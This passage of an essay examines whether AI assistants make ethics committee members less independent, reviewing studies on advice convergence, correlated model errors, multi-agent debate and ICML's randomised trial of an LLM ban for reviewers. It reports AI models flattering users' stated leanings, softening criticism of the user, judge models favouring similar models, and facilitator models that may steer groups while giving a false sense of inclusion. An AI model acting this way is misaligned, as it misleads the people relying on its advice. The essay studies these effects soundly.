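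Each conversation in this experiment opened with a message telling the AI which way the participant was leaning. A reviewer who does the same will get advice slanted towards her own view. If she hides her leaning, she will probably get a more balanced answer, but also one closer to the answers her colleagues get if they hide theirs. The experiment didn't test this, but its results suggest that panel members might converge more if they all ask neutral questions.

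### Learning the same facts or making the same mistakes

People can converge because they have learned something. Conlon and Schwardmann believe this explains much of their result. Talking to the AI made participants 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Participants converged more in conversations where the AI stated more objective facts or raised a larger share of arguments against the participant's leaning and, in tasks with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer.

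Other explanations had less support. People did not converge more when conversations were longer or when the AI asked more questions, so extra time to reflect was probably not the cause. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often. This fits the authors' theory that experienced users expect some flattery, discount it, and keep the useful part of the advice.

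These comparisons between conversations are only correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign which facts came up. Even so, they usefully qualify the trolley experiments, in which removing the argument made no difference. The content of advice seems to matter when it tells people something they don't already know.

But convergence alone cannot show whether a panel has become better informed or less independent. Suppose one member of the dementia panel guesses that 20% of patients will later resist a procedure they agreed to, and another guesses 60%. The true figure is 40%, so their errors cancel when the guesses are averaged. Both then ask an assistant and move halfway towards its answer. If the answer is 40%, their guesses become 30% and 50%, both closer to the truth. If the answer is 10%, their guesses become 15% and 35%. The gap narrows from 40 points to 20 in either case,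 but after the wrong answer both guesses are too low, so averaging them no longer cancels the errors.

To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know what people do when the AI is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann did not deliberately give participants wrong advice, and higher average accuracy is not enough to distinguish the cases. In the calculation for the eleven-member panel, following an adviser half the time made each member more accurate but the majority decision less accurate. The moral tasks had no agreed answers, so errors could not be measured.

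A panel can also lose independence while its members still disagree. If a sycophantic assistant writes the case for approval for the five members who favor it and the case for rejection for the six who oppose it, the panel will be as divided as before. But both sides will be presenting the assistant's arguments, and anything it left out of both cases will be missing from those arguments.

After talking to the AI in the experiment, people with opposite leanings also became more alike in their guesses about what other participants would choose, by 0.11 standard deviations. They seem to have treated the advice as a clue to other people's opinions. A committee member who did this might expect her colleagues to agree with her AI assistant and hesitate to raise an objection missing from its advice.

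### Could people start to reason alike?

An hour-long experiment provides little evidence about the effects of years of use. The review by Sourati and colleagues describes a feedback loop in which people absorb expressions and ideas that are common in the models' output, then use them in text that others read. This could affect even people who never use AI, since people tend to match the tone and wording of those they talk to.

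The review cites signs of this in writing. Styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, and college application essays written with AI tend to resemble those of affluent applicants. Its argument about ideas draws on older creativity research, which found that cues in people's surroundings affect which memories and ideas come to mind. If an assistant gives millions of people the same cue, fewer of them may have the thoughts their own experience would have suggested. A former nurse on the dementia panel might remember a patient who fought off an injection, unless an assistant has already turned her attention to autonomy and scientific need.

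Developers have found that models solve hard problems better when they write out explicit steps in order. Sourati and colleagues also worry that the spread of this method may discourage intuitive and associative thinking, which is harder to set out in steps. This could harm moral review, because an objection often begins as a feeling that something is wrong, and the reviewer may need time to work out why.

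The evidence on writing only indirectly supports the claim that people take over an AI's moral judgments. People can adopt an assistant's phrasing and keep their own opinions, much as scientists kept theirs when journals standardised the format of papers. The review notes that models can simulate a wider range of perspectives than any single person holds, so someone who asks a model for unfamiliar objections might come away with more ideas than they started with. It also cites doubts about whether this simulated variety matches the real range of human opinion.

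### Trained reviewers and real cases

None of the main experiments above tested people who review moral questions as part of their job. The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels, who had no colleagues to answer to and usually decided within minutes. Their judgments had no serious consequences for anyone else. The trolley experiments took about five minutes and paid $1.25.

Ethics committee members might be harder to sway than the participants in these experiments because they have more time and responsibility, and some have dealt with similar cases for years. But most members are not ethics specialists, so untrained participants probably represent them better than they would represent doctors making a diagnosis. Members may also consult the same assistant dozens of times a year, whereas most of these experiments measured the effect of a single session.

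Studies of professionals come from neighbouring fields. For Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann's *Courts of Tomorrow*, researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Two of the groups received access to it, with different kinds of training. The study is large and set in a real institution, and judges sometimes face moral questions, but the design compares judges who have the tool with judges who don't. To learn whether judges take over an assistant's conclusions, researchers would have to give them different advice on the same case.

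*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* looked at how doctors revised their decisions with AI assistance, but the decisions were clinical and concerned one standard patient case. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which referees judged the scientific merit of real submissions to a machine-learning conference. Researchers have looked for AI's influence on skilled forecasters and have not detected it, which suggests that expertise may offer some protection, at least where people eventually learn whether they were right.

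The closest study of people with knowledge or experience of ethical decision-making is the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Participants judged which of two replies to dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" was more useful, one by the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and the other by GPT-4. The pilot did not measure whether the replies changed participants' minds, and a reviewer can find advice useful but still reject it.

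Some research has also studied groups, though not review panels. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) used AI models as facilitators in groups that were dividing money among charities. It warns that the models could steer a group's decision while giving members a false sense of inclusion, and it advises against judging such systems by user satisfaction alone.

*EthicAlly* (2025), which describes a prototype assistant for research ethics, notes that people in this field have been reluctant to run trials. It suggests that many committee members and other research ethics professionals may not want to consider AI in ethics review at all. This reluctance is understandable, but it leaves committees without evidence about a practice that some members may already have adopted in private.

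Researchers could run a suitable trial without putting any patient at risk by asking committee members to review old protocols in which a different committee had found a serious ethical problem. Some members would work alone, some would receive an AI summary that mentioned the problem, and the rest would receive one that left it out. If the members with the incomplete summary missed the problem more often than those who worked alone, the summary would have kept some of them from finding it themselves.

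## Would consulting different AI models restore independence?

A committee worried that an AI summary may be incomplete could ask its members to use different assistants. If Claude leaves out the patient who resists the needle, Gemini or ChatGPT might mention her. This safeguard, called model diversity, uses AI systems from different developers or with different designs so that their errors may differ. It is cheap and easy to arrange, but it only helps if the errors do differ.

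### Measuring whether models share mistakes

Counting how often two models give the same answer is a poor test of their independence, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are independent.

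A measure called error consistency corrects for this by comparing how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if they were independent and equally accurate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. A score of 0 means that they overlap no more than independent models would.

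Goel and colleagues found two faults in this measure. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores confidence, even though a model that gives an answer a 51% chance differs little from one that gives it 49%. So they built a measure that compares the probabilities each model assigns to every possible answer. Using it, they found that leading models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable.

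The researchers also had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. If this bias extends to moral arguments, a rival company's assistant could judge an AI-written submission too favourably.

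Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

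Those were exam questions with an answer key. The same researchers also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to a committee's work because it calls for judgment. They counted any difference from a human's rating as an error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, errors correlated at about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because any quirk in the human's rating would look like an error that both models shared. Scoring AI systems against one ethics committee's past verdicts would have the same problem.

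In a simulation of hiring, each of 20 employers picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Independent judges would presumably also have rejected some of those applicants as unsuitable. But the result suggests that 20 committees could all overlook the same objection even if each chose its own AI assistant.

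### Three forecasting models from three developers

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested models on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question, and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) to get the error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Under the formula for the effective number of reviewers, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more like them would never raise that above 1.3.

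This correlation is less informative than it looks. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions resolved as yes, two people who picked their probabilities at random would have an error correlation of 0.75. Spiro's figure does show that averaging the three forecasts gains little, but that could be because some events are hard to predict. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

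Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved in the models' direction, but also towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence that no influence existed. It also used forecasts from shortly after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for two months and none of the three models in the study had been released.

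The last part of the study compared which topics the models and the human forecasters got wrong. Their errors were already similar before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology, for example, both people and models overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points. The similarity disappeared after the release, but with so few topics and only 60 later questions, the change could easily be due to chance.

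Spiro concludes that the models probably learned these biases from human writing. The finding is tentative because it rests on five topics, but it would matter a great deal to a committee that consults several models to guard against mistakes peculiar to one. If all the models have learned the mistakes people already make, a member who consults three of them may just have her own bias confirmed.

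### Do different models raise the same objections?

Two reviewers can reject a proposal for entirely different reasons, and a panel needs that variety of reasons as much as it needs the votes. The best evidence on this comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own referees wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest.

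The researchers paired each criticism with every criticism that another reviewer made of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from different models, compared with 3.4% of pairs from different people.

Part of that sixfold gap comes from the length of the reviews. The models could make at most five criticisms and made about four on average, while people made about nine. Two identical lists of four criticisms match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, but two identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81, or 11%. Even allowing for this difference, the models were much more alike than the people were. The models came close to the highest score they could reasonably get, while people reached less than a third of theirs.

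A model and a person made the same point in only 5.1% of pairs. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human referee had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. A panel of people could therefore gain a good deal from its first AI reviewer, but the second and third would mostly repeat the first.

*Nature* referees assess evidence and methods, so this is only indirect evidence about ethics review. Nobody has measured the overlap on moral questions, but I expect it to be at least as large, because the models have no data or code to examine and must rely on familiar considerations.

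Baumann and colleagues report similar results from a machine-learning conference in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They generated AI reviews of 60 submissions. The average similarity in meaning between reviews of the same paper was 0.882 for AI reviews and 0.811 for human ones. Such scores also reflect shared style, but the difference grew when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries did not cause it. The models' ratings correlated at 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human ratings.

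Applicants can easily exploit these shared preferences. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers without improving the science, AI reviewers scored the papers an average of 0.45 points higher. A research group that polished its dementia submission with one assistant might make it more appealing to every model the reviewers consult.

### What would independent models look like?

Every claim that models agree too much depends on an estimate of how much independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed how much the choice of estimate matters. They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.

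The earlier estimates accounted for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly, but guess on the hard half and are right half the time. Each model is right on 75% of the test, so from accuracy alone, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of questions. The actual figure is 75%, which gives an error consistency of 0.33 even though the models guess independently.

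When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. A second experiment suggests that this does not refute the earlier findings, because the adjustment can hide similarity between models. Jo and colleagues had estimated each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. When they repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, those models also looked independent, because any mistake they all made counted as proof that the question was hard. As the researchers added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared.

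For the leaderboard with the commercial models, Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the method cannot detect the similarity.

If every assistant fails on advance consent, a second assistant's approval is worth very little to a review panel, whether they fail because the question is hard or because their developers trained them on the same text. But the reason they fail affects what the panel should do instead. If the question is hard only for AI models, members should rely more on people. If it is hard for everyone, people will also make mistakes, and the panel might prefer a decision it can reverse.

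### Models that disagree about right and wrong

Moral questions might be an exception, because some studies have found a lot of disagreement between models. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who has social anxiety. Two models blamed the woman, two blamed her sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both.

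The models generally disagreed with one another, although each was fairly consistent when asked again. Their combined verdicts came close to the Reddit consensus, which suggests that some of their individual errors cancelled out. This is the best evidence for mixing models. But the models were already old at the time of the study, and three of the seven were small ones that the researchers ran themselves.

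Newer models agree more, at least on textbook cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from different developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five gave the same verdict on 79. Madur describes agreement on the other 21 as close to chance, largely because those scenarios were selected for disagreement. The reported averages imply that only one model dissented in about 15 of the 21, so at least four of the five models agreed on roughly 94 of the 100 scenarios. The exact figure is less reliable because half of the scenarios were variations on twenty cases. Machidon and colleagues also found that leading models gave the same verdict 91% of the time on short, clear cases.

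Advance consent for people with dementia is a complicated question with no clear answer. The scenarios that divided Madur's models were mostly ones that philosophers also dispute, and Russo, Nozza and Röttger found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that models match human moral judgments only when people largely agree. The dementia panel might therefore get conflicting verdicts from different assistants. How useful that would be depends on why the assistants disagree.

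### Distinct reasoning or unstable answers?

If two models disagree because they reason differently, each should give the same verdict when someone rewords the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with four models and 2,939 Reddit conflicts. Small edits, such as an irrelevant extra sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question unchanged. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, although the facts were the same.

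The instructions mattered too. Two different models given the same text agreed 70.8% of the time on average. When the researchers kept the model and text the same and changed only the order or position of the instructions, the model agreed with itself 72% to 78% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the instructions, because the test of instructions used a sample with more of the changeable cases. Even so, a member might see nearly as much disagreement from changing how she asks as from changing assistants.

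Some differences between models do persist. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge 200 posts from the same forum. They asked each model in five different ways and took the majority verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the narrator at fault in 94% of cases, while a small Qwen model did so in 58%. The two models must have disagreed on at least 36% of the posts, and the wording of a single question can't explain that gap.

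But the study mostly shows a difference in strictness. A strict examiner and a lenient one can notice the same faults in an essay and still give it different grades. If all the assistants overlook the patient who resists, the panel gains little from having one that rejects more proposals than the others.

All the models also softened their judgments when the user was the person at fault. They left out between 28% and 46% of the criticisms they had made when the narrator was a third party.

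The news article *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama also share a tendency to favour inaction in moral dilemmas and to answer "no" more often than "yes". If so, a panel whose members all ask "Should we approve this study?" might get different advice about the same study from a panel whose members all ask "Should we block it?", whichever assistants they use.

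I think both explanations are partly right, but neither kind of disagreement is what a panel most needs. Unstable answers would make members' errors less alike, as tossing a coin would, without giving them any new reasons. Disagreement may still be a useful sign that a question is difficult, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models tended to disagree on the same cases that made them stop and recheck their reasoning. Agreement doesn't show that a question is easy, because models can also agree on a question that people dispute.

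### What happens when models talk to one another

Some AI tools have several copies of a model, called agents, discuss a question before reporting an answer. A committee might take their agreement for the result of a real debate. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested whether such agents keep their different views.

Each of their groups had 25 agents with assigned roles, such as nurse, accountant or retiree. The researchers told equal numbers of agents to argue for and against a position on abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of politics. The agents then wrote ten rounds of arguments, and from the second round on they read what other agents had written. The researchers also ran the same agents alone, so that each saw only its own earlier text.

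In 98 of 108 runs, opinions varied less among agents in groups than among the same agents working alone. The variance fell by 44% even when the agents worked alone, and nearly all of that drop came after the first round, when they no longer had instructions about how strongly to express their views. It fell by 86% in groups where every agent read all the others.

The groups usually finished with more extreme views than they started with instead of settling on a compromise. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side. A language model's answer depends on the text it is given, so once slightly more of that text favours one side, the next replies are likely to favour it too. The agents all read those replies in the next round. By the end, 25 agents may be repeating an imbalance that began with a few of them.

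Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to tell agents to rely more on their own views, another was to make them reason from their assigned roles, and the third was to hide who wrote each argument and accept an agent's change of mind only if it held regardless of which side the agent read first. All three preserved some variety, but none prevented its loss, and they mostly delayed it by about one round.

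The models were small and far less capable than today's best, so larger ones might keep their assigned views longer. Each group also used copies of a single model, so the experiment tested different instructions rather than different models. A group with models from several companies might converge more slowly. Until someone tests that, a committee that uses several agents should ask for the answer each agent gave before it read the others'.

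### Which differences are worth having?

Choosing assistants from different developers helps a little. Two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the leaderboard with the commercial models and about 7 on the other. On both leaderboards, models from different companies still shared far more wrong answers than expected by chance. Brand names can also be a poor guide to whether two models are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

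Different training data might help more, since Spiro lists shared training text among the likely causes of shared errors. But Spiro could not separate its effect from those of similar training methods and design, and none of these studies varied only the training data.

Changing the instructions has the best evidence as a way to produce different answers. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied replies by changing the prompt, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed many verdicts by rearranging the instructions. Members of the dementia panel could ask one assistant several questions, such as what a nurse, a daughter or the later patient might object to. The variety may be lost if the assistant then combines the replies into one recommendation. Nobody has tested whether this approach finds objections that a committee would otherwise miss.

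The idea of consulting models that represent different moral traditions has little support so far. Madur asked the models to name the ethical theory behind each verdict. At least 75% of the time, they named either utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They rarely named care ethics, which starts from relationships and dependence and seems most likely to draw attention to a frightened patient.

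The developers' models differed somewhat. Gemini 3 Flash chose utilitarianism about 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 leaned most towards deontology. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that developers' models give different weight to values such as loyalty, though from a small sample. But when Madur let the models reason for longer, every model changed its stated theory more often than its verdict. So a model may be attaching a theory to a verdict it reached some other way. Telling a model to reason as a care ethicist could likewise change the theory it states without changing its verdict.

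The largest difference in any of these studies was between people and models. In the *Nature* study, a person's criticisms rarely matched those of another person or of an AI model, while the models often matched one another. If a member of the dementia panel has consulted one assistant and has time for a second opinion, she would probably learn more from a dementia nurse than from another assistant.

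## Would it help to have reviewers deliberate without AI?

If different assistants tend to overlook the same objections, a panel could ask its members to work without AI for part or all of the review. There are at least four ways to do this. A full ban forbids members to use AI on a case from the day they receive the papers until they decide. A closed session forbids it only while the panel meets, usually by keeping phones and laptops out of the room. A judgment-first procedure lets members consult AI only after they have recorded their own judgment and reasons. A reserved group is a few members who never consult AI on the case, although their colleagues may.

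| Form | Where AI can no longer influence members | Where it still can |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Anywhere between receiving the papers and voting, if members comply | Secret use, and what members learned from AI before the case |
| Closed session | The discussion and the vote | Summaries and advice that members read beforehand |
| Judgment-first procedure | Each member's first judgment | Any later change of mind |
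| Reserved group | The reserved members' votes, if they cast them before hearing their colleagues | The other members' votes |

Suppose a member of the dementia panel reads an AI summary the night before the meeting, and it leaves out the patient who resists the needle. A closed session would come too late to help the panel member. A full ban or a judgment-first procedure would have made her read the protocol herself, if she had followed the rule. With a reserved group, she could still overlook the patient, but some of her colleagues would not have read the summary.

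None of these rules affects AI-written submissions, which every member still has to read. But a closed session is easy to enforce, because the chair can see whether anyone has a phone out.

### Where one conference drew the line

The best evidence on such rules comes from scientific peer review. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026 and had nearly 18,000 reviewers. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, original and important, which rarely requires moral judgment. They also work alone at home, so their experience is better evidence about full bans than about closed sessions.

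ICML gave each reviewer one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage, except for accidental use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could ask a model to explain a concept, find related work or polish a finished review. They could not ask it to name strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

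The permissive policy also prohibited asking an LLM for a summary of the paper, though many people would say a summary helps with understanding. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that summaries conflicted with their goal of keeping human assessment central to reviewing. An ethics committee would have the same reason to forbid summaries.

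ICML's sample workflow for the permissive policy is close to a judgment-first procedure. The reviewer reads the paper and may ask a model about the mathematics. Without the model, she then writes her own summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and her verdict with three main reasons. She returns to the model only after that, to polish the wording.

Understanding and judging are harder to separate in ethics than in reviewing papers. A reviewer can have an equation explained without learning whether the paper is any good. But if a member of the dementia panel asks what advance consent is, the answer may well include the standard argument for it. A committee that copied ICML's rule would need its own examples of what members may ask. It might let them ask what the law means by "capacity" but not which ethical issues the protocol raises.

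ICML chose two policies because its reviewers disagreed. In a survey with 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. Authors could require the ban for their own paper if they were willing to follow it as reviewers, and 29.4% of main-track papers had this requirement.

### What happened when ICML randomised the ban

ICML randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of them were willing to follow either policy and were assigned only papers whose authors allowed AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* compares their reviews of 940 papers that had at least one review from each group.

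Reviewers in the two groups were equally confident and gave almost identical scores, with an average difference of 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Those under the permissive policy wrote slightly longer reviews, by 199 characters on average.

ICML also randomly moved 1,686 of the papers whose authors allowed AI use in reviewing to reviewers who were banned from using it. It accepted 27.0% of these papers, compared with 26.5% of the 15,191 it did not move. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, rated reviews slightly higher when the paper stayed under the permissive policy. About half of that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for review length.

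Observational research had suggested a larger effect. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews and found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers. But the reviewers had chosen whether to use AI, and hurried or lenient reviewers may use it more, a problem that randomisation removes.

Some reviewers in the trial still ignored the ban on AI. Software that detects AI-generated text classified 48.2% of the banned group's reviews as human-written, compared with 35.4% of the other group's. If that 12.8-point gap means the ban changed only about one review in eight, the difference in average scores between the groups would be only about an eighth of AI's effect on those reviews. The trial's margin of error was about 0.07 points, so AI could have raised or lowered the scores of those reviews by half a point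 without the trial detecting it.

Reviewers' own accounts suggest better compliance. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. If the gap in the trial was that wide, the trial would rule out effects larger than about 0.1 points. However, the survey included many reviewers who had chosen their policy, and it excluded those whom ICML had caught breaking the ban.

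The researchers argue that non-compliance alone cannot explain the near-zero effects, because the ban did change how reviewers used AI. That seems right, and such a ban probably makes little difference to the average score.

### Did AI make the reviewers more alike?

Reviewers can lose their independence without changing the panel's average score. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of recommending a borderline paper. Two independent reviewers will agree half the time. If both instead copy one answer from an AI assistant that also has a 50% chance of recommending the paper, they will always agree, but the average recommendation over many such papers will be the same.

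The trial's researchers did not report how often reviewers under each policy agreed or whether they raised the same weaknesses. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how much reviewers' criticisms overlapped, though without a randomised ban. Gusev had a language model list the problems raised in each review, then calculated, for pairs of reviews of the same paper, what share of the shorter list also appeared in the other review.

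At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews are already public. Each review also added less, even though reviews did not get shorter. On average, a third review contributed 6.12 new problems in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027.

AI was already common in these reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* used labels that classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. Gusev used a different detector, which also flags some reviews that people wrote and AI only polished. For the two latest conferences, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped 4.5 points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording explains little of this, since overlap rose by only half a point when Gusev had a model polish human reviews from before 2023.

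Reviewers who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so this does not prove that AI caused the overlap. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected, or something else may have changed. Gusev's results are compatible with the trial's, because reviews can overlap more while average scores stay the same.

ICML could test this with data it already has. If AI makes reviewers more alike, reviews of the 1,686 papers it moved under the AI ban should overlap less than reviews of the papers it did not move.

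NeurIPS, another conference about as large as ICML, is running an experiment with better records. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to one of three conditions: working without AI, chatting freely with a model that the conference provides, or using the same model with more structured guidance. The conference logs every exchange, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition.

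The logs should show what reviewers asked for, which ICML could learn only from the reviewers themselves. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with models it has not approved, but the logs will not show whether someone in the unassisted condition opened a chatbot in another window. The organisers had not published any results by early December 2026.

### How many reviewers broke the ban

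ICML assigned its ban on LLM use only to reviewers who had asked for it or said they would accept either policy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 of these reviewers still broke it, in 795 reviews. The organisers had put hidden markers in the submitted files that could leave traces in a review if someone gave the file to a model and copied its output. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

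The ICML organisers deleted the 795 reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. ICML requires authors to supply a reviewer for each submission, and 398 of the 506 offenders were reviewing under that rule. The organisers rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398 reviewers.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless use. ICML probably caught only a minority of the reviewers who broke the ban, since the 506 it caught were fewer than 5% of those under the ban, while 22.5% of the survey's respondents admitted breaking it.

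The permissive policy was no easier to follow. Among its reviewers, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, most often brainstorming feedback or questions. Another 40.7% had a model check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. Reviewers who admitted to doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they had not known what was allowed. One said the model may have influenced them to change their final judgment.

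Some respondents concluded that only a complete ban is defensible, since any permitted use tends to grow. Others thought that unenforceable rules punish only honest reviewers. The trial's researchers agree more with the second group and recommend clear guidance, better incentives and shared norms over strict rules that nobody can enforce.

But a rule can work even if it can't be enforced. Among reviewers who used no AI and explained why, 61.7% cited the policy. An ethics committee could similarly expect conscientious members to obey a ban and a few others to ignore it. The committee has no penalty comparable to rejecting a member's own paper, so it would depend even more on members' willingness to comply. If the ban stops only the conscientious, the members who keep using AI at home will also be the least likely to mention it.

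### Judging before seeing the advice

Requiring members to form their own judgments before they consult AI is less demanding than having them deliberate without it. This approach is based on the assumption that advice has more influence on people who have not yet made up their minds.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a study of 1,339 Greek teachers, may be relevant to this question, though it did not vary the order. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, while others saw one with a single correct answer, for which the fair grade was 2.

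Although the list made the fair grade easy to work out, teachers who saw the harsh suggestion missed that grade by an average of 1.39 points when the suggestion was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 points when it was attributed to AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 22%. The label made no significant difference when the suggestion was too generous.

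If committee members behave like the teachers, they will find it harder to overrule an AI system that wrongly objects to a study than a colleague who does. A mistaken approval from AI would sway them no more than one from a colleague, but it might sway them as much. The experiment can't show how much that is, because no teachers graded the exercise without a suggestion.

*First Impressions* (2026) varied whether people read AI summaries of customer reviews before or after the reviews themselves. The summaries had the most influence on people who saw them first, while people who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. That supports reading the source before the summary, but the participants had formed their opinions from other customers' advice rather than by working through the question themselves.

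Many experiments ask people to judge before they see AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI system's prediction and explanation before giving a final answer. Researchers use this design to measure how much the advice mattered by comparing the two answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "correct self-reliance" for keeping a right answer after wrong advice, and "over-reliance" for abandoning it.

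People do not reliably keep their first judgments after consulting an AI. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment stated which way they were leaning, and those in Teng and colleagues' study rated each act, before a conversation with an AI changed their views. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their own first estimate, but also cites clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong disagreement.

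Confidence seems to offer some protection against deferring to an AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis adjusted for whether each answer was right, so confident people apparently kept wrong answers as well as right ones. With so few participants, the 42% figure is uncertain.

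Recording members' first judgments can help a panel even if the members later abandon them. Suppose seven members of the dementia panel write down a rejection, consult their AI assistants and arrive at the meeting in favour of the submission. Without the record, the chair would see only their agreement and wouldn't know to ask each of them what changed their mind. If they all give the same reason, the panel can examine it as one argument instead of counting seven separate changes of mind.

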